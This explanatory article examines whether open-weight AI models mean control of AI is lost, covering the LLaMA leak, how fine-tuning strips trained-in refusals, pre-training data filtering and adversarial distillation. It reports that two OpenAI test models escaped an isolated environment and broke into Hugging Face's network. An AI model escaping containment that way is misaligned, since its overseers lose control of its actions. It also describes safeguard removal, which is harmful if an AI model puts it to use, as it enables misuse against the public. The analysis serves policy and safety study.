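# Open-weight AI models and the claim that control of AI is already lost

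## What the claim says and what it assumes

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, so anyone can run the model and alter it. Well-known examples are LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in 2023, and the models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since released. Many commentators conclude from the spread of such models that control of AI is already lost. Others agree that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but dispute that this settles whether more capable future models can be controlled.

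Security technologist Bruce Schneier states the claim bluntly in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay for Foreign Policy that he posted on his blog on August 3, 2026. He starts from an incident that summer, when two OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. He argues that people never specify a goal completely, so a capable model can always meet a request in a way that nobody wanted. He also argues that no laboratory has a monopoly on such abilities. Much of what an AI system can do depends on its harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and what it can act on, and a small, cheap open model in a good harness can match a leading one. He says that the Czech company Aisle, for example, used a smaller model to reproduce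 the results of Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. He adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals the American models and is free to download, so no guardrail can bind the people who use it. He puts any remaining American lead at a few months.

Schneier concludes from this that every attempt at control is futile, and he lists restricting models to chosen users, export controls on models and chips, refusing certain kinds of query, mandatory kill switches, and a pause in AI research. He writes that most of these apply to only one country, most do not affect models people run on their own machines, and all ignore the pace of development worldwide. He adds that restrictions hurt defenders, since Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in after the American ones refused. Regulation would have to be global,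 which he thinks is close to impossible, so he argues that the United States should promise not to ban models with strong cyber abilities and should use the best AI for defense.

Two of his three grounds are qualified with "most", but his verdict covers every measure on the list. The opening incident also supports less than it seems to. The models that escaped were OpenAI's own and were being tested inside the company, so the incident is evidence about how well a developer contains its systems, and has little bearing on what happens once weights are public.

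Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a narrower case to Hall in September 2026, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers will probably not keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, which is a reason to oppose the restrictions even if they worked.

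Matt Asay, who runs developer relations at the database company MongoDB, had made a similar argument about DeepSeek in April 2025. Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'* reproduces long extracts, in which he writes that no country, company or government can contain open source that a community builds, and that those who try are "attempting to dam an ocean". He argues that shutting down Hugging Face would not stop the tens of thousands of developers who adapt and extend the models. He compares this to Linux, the free operating system that began as one programmer's project and became a worldwide standard. TechSpot also quotes him as saying that export controls and embargoes do not reach open source.

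This pessimism about control predates all of these models. After the LLaMA leak, Schneier and Waldo (2023) already judged in *Open-Source LLMs* that it was too late for large companies to pull back. But they drew a milder conclusion then, that controlling the technology would take an entirely different approach from regulating the large players. Three years later, Schneier lists so many measures as futile that very few approaches remain.

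### Weights, training and running a model

A language model generates text through a very long calculation. A program turns the existing text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This code is short and fairly standard. A strong model differs from a useless one mostly in the values of its weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

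Training finds those values. In the first stage, pre-training, the program predicts the next fragment of an existing text, measures how wrong it was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, describes pre-training as the stage that takes the most computing power. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, and usually teach it to refuse harmful requests.

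Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The developer pays once for training compute, the calculations that produce the model, while whoever runs the model pays for inference compute with every answer. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the training run without paying for it, though running the model may still be expensive. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others fit on a personal device. The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, which changes its behavior at a small fraction of the original cost.

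A closed model stays on machines that its developer runs or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore switch it off for everyone, which nobody can do to a model that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an example. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

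An open-weight model is also not the same as open-source software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model by what a user needs to run it: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to compute its output for any input. Open source requires more. Bengio and colleagues define it as making the essential components, such as weights, training data, source code and documentation, public under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose, although people still disagree about which components are essential. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who compile an index of openness in AI, classed DeepSeek's models as "at best 'open weights'" because the company had not released its training data or crucial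 parts of the training process.

This weakens Asay's comparison with Linux. A volunteer can use the Linux source code to write the next version on a laptop. DeepSeek's weights let a volunteer adapt the existing model, but building a better one from scratch takes another training run. As one reader replied on Slashdot, that costs millions even with DeepSeek's efficient methods.

### Three things that "control" can mean

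Much of the dispute arises because people use "control" to mean different powers. Control of copies is the power to recall, patch or limit a model after its release. Control of use is the power to stop or punish particular uses of a model. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and control of the frontier is the power to decide whether, how fast and under what conditions anyone builds more capable models.

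Control of copies is gone for Kimi K3, because Moonshot has no access to the copies people have downloaded. Some control of use remains, though it is patchy and often late, as it is with most crime. A court can still convict someone who uses the model to break into a bank, and a cloud company can still close the account of a customer who runs it for fraud. Neither fact determines whether Moonshot, OpenAI or anybody else will be free to train a much stronger successor.

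(A further sense, common in AI safety, is whether a system behaves as its operators want and stops when they tell it to. The escape of OpenAI's test models was a failure of that kind. It can happen with open and closed models alike.)

Sorting Schneier's list by these senses shows how much ground his verdict has to cover.

| Measure he calls futile | What it acts on | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
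| Restricting a model to chosen users | Access to a closed model | Use |
| Export controls on models | Who abroad may receive or reach a model | Use |
| Refusing certain queries | What a model will help with | Use |
| Compulsory kill switches | Systems already in operation | Copies |
| Export controls on chips | Computing power available abroad | Mainly the frontier |
| Pausing AI research | Whether stronger models come into being | The frontier |

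His point about models that people run locally is an argument against the first four. It is a weak argument against a pause or a limit on chips, because those act before there is a model to run. For these two, he has to rely on his other arguments, that national measures don't restrict other countries and that those countries are moving fast.

Some writers accept that control over released copies is lost but still want to govern frontier development. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that stopping frontier development "does not require banning open weight models", since groups outside the leading laboratories lack the computing power to turn those models into something stronger. danielms discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models, so he has a stake in that conclusion. Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model when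 they publish it, but that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points.

### The argument, premise by premise

Schneier, Stoica and Asay each leave some steps unstated. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows.

1. **Nobody can recall released weights.** Copies sit on machines that the developer neither owns nor can see. Few people on any side dispute this.

2. **Safeguards on released weights do not hold.** A filter that runs beside the model disappears when the user leaves it out, and fine-tuning can undo refusals that the developer trained in. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press reports that removal sometimes takes only minutes. It also tells how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model, stripped of its guardrails, how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. The answer proves that the refusal was gone; whether the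 instructions would have worked is a separate matter. There is also some evidence for a sturdier safeguard. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), leaving harmful topics out of the pre-training data seems to resist misuse better than later modifications, though the techniques remain immature.

3. **Developers can copy capabilities cheaply.** The chief method is distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. If it works well enough, a company that guards its weights still gives away part of their value with every answer it sells.

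4. **Open-weight models stay close behind the frontier.** The usual measure is the lag, the time between a closed model's reaching some level and an open-weight model's matching it. Hedlin cites an estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise gives several months for advanced models in general. Much depends on the yardstick. Laboratories hold stronger models than they sell, and danielms thinks that these are far ahead of the open-weight ones, at least in AI research, and probably pulling further away.

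5. **No measure works unless every country joins.** If one government restricts its developers, users turn to models from elsewhere, as Hugging Face did.

6. **Therefore nobody can control AI.**

### The missing premise

The first two premises concern a particular model. They imply that whatever Kimi K3 can do today, somebody will still be able to do with it in ten years, with or without Moonshot's consent. That conclusion is serious, and for some dangers it may matter most. A threshold capability is an ability that poses most of its danger once a model reaches a fixed level; guiding a novice through making a pathogen might be one. If released weights have passed such a level, slowing the next generation of models does not remove the danger.

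Premises 3 and 4 extend the result from one model to a succession of them. Suppose a closed model first reaches some ability at a date *t* and open-weight models follow after a lag *L*. Then nobody can withhold that ability from *t* + *L* onward. With a lag of six months, an ability that first appears in January 2027 is public by July 2027. If a treaty or a chip shortage had delayed its first appearance until January 2030, the same premises would make it public in July 2030. The premises fix the lag but not the date when a closed model first reaches the ability, and control of the frontier concerns that date.

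The argument gets from "nobody can recall this model" to "nobody can control AI" only if building more capable models requires nothing that governments could withhold. If that is true, *t* is as far beyond governments' control as the copies are, and Schneier is right about everything on his list. If it is false, the argument still rules out kill switches and much that depends on refusals, but it doesn't rule out a pause or limits on chips.

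Defenders of the claim have a good reply based on premise 5. They can say that if the leading American laboratories are stopped, a Chinese company a few months behind becomes the leader, so the pause gains only those months. This assumes that the company can keep up its pace with nobody ahead, but if it caught up partly by distillation, it would no longer have a stronger model to learn from. The reply also assumes that the company's own government will let it continue. "Every country" is also too strong, since a pause needs the agreement only of countries where somebody could carry out the next large training run. That could mean two governments or fifty, depending on how scarce the necessary chips, power and skill are.

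Premise 4 rests on an unstated assumption that someone will keep publishing strong models. Companies release weights because it suits them and their governments allow it, and both can change. A July 2026 article in Tech Policy Press describes China as moving toward a rule that its most capable models stay closed, while the United States already uses export controls as a de facto licensing system. If both governments continued in this direction, the lag could grow even if copying became no harder, and only a leak, a theft or a release from a third country would close it.

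## Why released weights cannot be recalled

Meta's LLaMA was the first language model from a major technology company to leak to the public, and it leaked from a restricted release. Meta announced the family of four models on February 24, 2023, and invited researchers to apply for copies. It considered applications case by case and allowed only noncommercial use. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quotes Meta's reasoning that few researchers had full access to large language models because training and running them took so many resources, and that this limited access held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation.

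*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the models that the applicants would receive. The largest has 65.2 billion weights. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, a total of 1,022,362 hours of chip time. Developing the whole family of models took roughly five months on about as many chips. The team wanted models that would need little computing power to run, so it trained fairly small ones on more text than was usual for their size. The version with 13 billion weights ran on a single chip and beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks.

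On March 3 a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a small file that lets anyone download larger files from other people's computers. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding it to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta could choose whom to approve, but every approved applicant received a complete copy, and any one of them could defeat the approval process by sharing the files.

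Meta then tried to get the copies removed. According to *Legal issue(s)*, a notice osanseviero posted on Hugging Face, Meta had asked for a LLaMA page there to be taken down as an unauthorized distribution of its property. On March 20 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository, or project, that helped people download the weights, and about other users' copies of it. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

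None of this affected the torrents, and people were already running the models at home. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes one user who ran the largest version on a single A100 and another who ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. A third turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, though he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. People with bad intentions had no reason to hold off, but the article points out that the takedowns restrained researchers at Stanford, who withheld the weights of Alpaca, their variant of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta.

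On June 6, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, reproduced in full in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023), they argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before releasing it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what it had done since to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through a hosted service, which would have addressed the cause of the leak because researchers would never have received the weights.

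The leak had heated up the debate over open access, Fortune (2023) reported, and the senators conceded a good deal to the other side. They wrote that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. Their evidence of harm was thin. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Three months earlier, a security researcher had predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", but the only misuse in the wild that the senators cited was automated profiles and conversations on Tinder. There may have been more, since spam isn't labeled with the model that wrote it.

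After the leak, Meta chose to release the weights of later models itself. In July 2023, four months after its notice to GitHub, it published the weights of a stronger successor, Llama 2, for general download. It continued releasing weights up to Llama 4 in April 2025. Bengio and colleagues list Llama 4 as an open-weight model, though they note that the Llama licenses are restrictive and that Meta does not release its training code.

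### Why the copies stay out of reach

A model with 65 billion weights sounds too large to pass around, but the files are small by modern standards. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. People who only want to run the model can round the weights more coarsely, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values, and the largest LLaMA model needs

65.2 billion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 32.6 billion bytes,

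or about 33 gigabytes (slightly more in practice, because the file also stores scaling factors). That fits on a cheap memory stick. A 100-megabit home connection can download it in about three quarters of an hour.

Models have grown since then, but not enough to change this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The same calculation gives 1.4 terabytes, which matches the size Forkast reports. The home connection would take about 31 hours to download the weights, and they would fit on one external hard drive. Running such a model takes far more hardware than storing it, but a recall would have to reach stored copies too, because a copy left unused on a drive for five years still works once somebody finds a machine that can run it.

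BitTorrent, the system used to spread LLaMA, makes removal even harder. The torrent file lists a digital fingerprint for each piece of the model's files but doesn't contain the files themselves. A downloader's program finds other people who have the pieces, checks each piece against its fingerprint, and starts passing pieces on to others. This check makes a piece from a stranger as reliable as one from the person who started the torrent. Because downloaders get pieces from one another, a court has no central server to shut down, and every new downloader can add to the supply.

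Once the files are on a user's machine, the user can run the model without the developer's involvement. The program reads the weights from the disk and needs no internet connection. No company sees the requests or can refuse them, and the only logs are those the user chooses to keep.

The developer also cannot correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone found a similar flaw in that model, OpenAI could publish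 a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from GitHub or Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But motivated misusers need only one copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere. This is why the UK's AI Security Institute, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, calls the misuse risk from open models' growing cyber capabilities "persistent and irreversible".

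### Why trained-in refusals come off

Since a developer can't fix a model after release, it has to make the model safe beforehand. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a weak safeguard, because it happens after the model has learned most of what it knows and leaves that knowledge largely in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A little more training can then bring a hidden ability back.

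Researchers have tried to make these safeguards sturdier, with limited success. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This can happen without any intent to cause harm. Circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

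Many users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards have already been removed. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had delayed its release for extra safety testing.

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, which was a sensible test because it treated the refusals as already gone. The company released the model after concluding that the fine-tuned version was no more dangerous than other existing models. But each release raises the level of what already exists, so a series of releases can each pass this comparison while the total risk keeps growing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that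 neither presented a comparable evaluation.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If retraining can revive what a model has learned, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on biology by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of documents and others on a filtered one. A simple filter flagged documents that contained several terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the pre-training collection. The strict version discarded all of them. In a milder version, a small language model reread the flagged documents for the last part of training and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

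The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and on one form of that biology test they did no better than chance. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this attack, which used more than ten times as much retraining as defenses added after the initial training had withstood.

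That is still not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run it could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 building the question sets and documents used in the experiment, and those cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

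Filtering also does nothing about information that a user supplies. When the team gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, they answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defenses survived an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. (If the text is that easy to find, of course, a person could read it without a model.)

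Results from filtering elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering gpt-oss's training data proved ineffective. They conclude that filtering can work when it covers a whole field of science, but works less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where the skills attackers need are hard to separate from those defenders need.

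In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Maier explains that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data of an intermediate training stage and in the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For the open release it removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

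To measure the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

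| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but prevented only about a sixth of the gain in ability. The extra training raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's without filtering and 47.7 points above it with filtering.

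Part of the reason may be that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, whose weights already contained whatever it had learned about security, while O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch. The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming probably matters too, since a model that gets better at understanding code also gets better at finding its flaws. The scores also measure only the model as Moonshot released it, not how much of the missing sixth a user could restore by retraining it on security material.

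AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release meets that standard because, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the standard, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss, is relative to closed models and loosens as they improve. Once the weights are out, anyone who wants help with an attack has a free model that solves 81 percent of these tasks, whereas Moonshot's previous model solved a third.

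A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai, another Chinese company, did this with its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software and, unlike a filter, lets the developer change its mind about the release.

### What the leaked weights were worth

The leak ended Meta's control over the copies of LLaMA, and no later measure could restore it. But the strongest language model that anyone could download was still well behind the closed models OpenAI was selling. On MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, the largest LLaMA model scored 63.4 percent, or 68.9 after brief fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues called this far from the state of the art, which they put at 77.4 percent for an OpenAI model. Eleven days after the torrent appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 and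 reported a score of 86.4 percent.

Having the weights did not let people build a better model either. Touvron and colleagues had published the architecture, the training settings and a list of the public data sources, so people largely knew how to train the model even without the leak. The downloaders lacked the computing power to do it. One of them could run the largest model on a single A100, but training it from scratch on that chip would have taken about 117 years. Many fine-tuned LLaMA cheaply, but they were adapting a model that was already behind.

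Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, a finished model. Without the cuts, this nearly tripled the score on the hacking test. Kimi K3's weights were public, so another group with enough chips could have started from the same model and skipped pre-training. danielms argues that outsiders lack the computing power to turn open weights into something stronger, but that depends on how much computing power this further training takes. Moonshot has said only that it used "substantially larger" computing power for post-training than before.

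## Copying capabilities by training on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that OpenAI offers distillation to customers as a service. The controversy is about companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use, a practice American laboratories call adversarial distillation.

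### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as a few hundred thousand programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then throws out duplicates, refusals and any answers that a program can show are wrong. Finally, it fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a collection usually has around a million prompts. He thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

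The mathematics depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt *x* with a series of text fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. At each position *t* it assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every fragment *v* in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The student assigns its own probability *q*(*v*). A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimize

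matching loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log [*p*(*v*) ÷ *q*(*v*)],

which falls to zero when the two models agree everywhere. A developer who sees only the text has to settle for

imitation loss = − Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ),

which falls as the student gives higher probability to the fragments that the teacher happened to pick.

If the teacher gives "so" a 60 percent chance, "therefore" 30 percent and "hence" 10 percent, a loss based on the teacher's probabilities gives the student all three numbers, while a loss based on its text gives the student only one word. Averaged over very many answers, the two losses differ only by a constant that the student can't affect, so they push the student in the same direction. But each answer carries much less information as text, so the copier needs more answers.

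Outsiders who train a "student" model on the outputs of a commercial "teacher" model usually have only the teacher's text. Commercial services return the answer and at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A student that splits text into different tokens couldn't directly use the full list of probabilities even if it were available. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone can compute the probability it assigns to every token.

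Full access also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each fragment of it. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on Moonshot's model, describes training nine specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distilling several teachers into one model in this way. Distillation was therefore part of making K3, and the dispute is over whether Claude was one of the teachers.

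*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes developers using a stronger model to invent new problems, clean up training data, and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that this grading matters much, because the grades are noisy and using a top model at that scale is too expensive.

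### Alpaca and the "no moat" memo

In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford introduced Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The generation started from only 175 examples written by people. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the students compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team also published some of Alpaca's mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

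That May, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. The engineer argued that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion weights what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. A chart in the memo put Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, at 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality, and Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93 percent. GPT-4 had produced those scores by grading the models' answers to 80 questions.

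Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested that kind of evidence the same month, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on various amounts of ChatGPT's output, up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original LLaMA and ChatGPT, and adding more imitation data hardly helped. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and neat structure, which people notice quickly, but not its factual knowledge.

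In the same experiments, starting from a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. The student model did improve on a narrow task when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on answers collected for that task. They concluded that closing the whole gap by imitation would take either an impractical amount of data or a much better base model.

### What reasoning traces changed

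By 2025, developers had better base models and a better kind of text to train them on, the reasoning trace. This is the long series of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Alpaca's training examples mostly gave the student model a finished answer. A trace also lets the student learn which approach to try first, when to check a step, and when to give up and start again.

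DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own model. When it released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, without using reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent.

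For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and that version reached only 47.0. For a model of this size, copying a good teacher worked far better than learning by trial and error. But DeepSeek thought that going beyond what existing models could do might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

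University groups soon got similar results with much smaller training sets. A Berkeley team trained Sky-T1 for about $450, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 in 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven hours of chip time. All three student models below have 32 billion weights and come from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Teacher's AIME score | Student's AIME score |
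|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.0% |

When made to think for longer, s1 reached 56.7 percent. These scores are rough. The exam has 30 questions, and the Sky-T1 and s1 teams scored the same starting model at 16.7 and 26.7 percent before training it, a difference of three questions.

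The low prices cover only the last step of training. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on as many as 18 trillion tokens. The thousand examples probably trained one of them to reason at greater length using mathematics it had already learned, since so few examples can't have taught it the subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on their whole pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the chosen thousand, which fits that explanation. The results therefore mean that somebody who already has a strong base model can quickly add a skill that a stronger model displays in its text, not that anyone can make a frontier model for a few hundred dollars.

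For this reason, closed developers now hide their models' reasoning from users and usually show a summary instead. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI tested whether this makes a difference by fine-tuning copies of one student model on either a teacher's exact reasoning or its summaries and final answers. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the students trained on exact reasoning mostly scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After a short round of reinforcement learning, they still led at the largest thinking budget, but the students trained on summaries did slightly better at smaller budgets. Exact reasoning therefore helps, but a student can still learn a good deal from summaries, and further training can reduce the difference.

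### The campaigns of 2026

Accusations against Chinese laboratories began with DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026, Google disclosed a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare notes, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

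Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account of this kind of copying. The company, which doesn't sell Claude in China, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It traced them through internet addresses, payment methods and request data that in some cases matched particular employees. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, or to grade answers against a set of criteria. Moonshot targeted coding and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

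CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The split below assumes that all three laboratories' exchanges were of similar length.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 325 billion |

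CNAS argues that the total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds the data used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude". The research group Epoch AI estimated that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times as much. But the division was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning data. The figures cover only what Anthropic detected, so the actual amounts could be higher. On this evidence, MiniMax and Moonshot were collecting enough data to matter, but DeepSeek, which prompted the initial alarm, might have been running little more than an experiment.

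Later reports gave much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity from December to August. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic's report attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. WDEZ lists Alibaba and Xiaomi among the seven Chinese laboratories involved and describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest.

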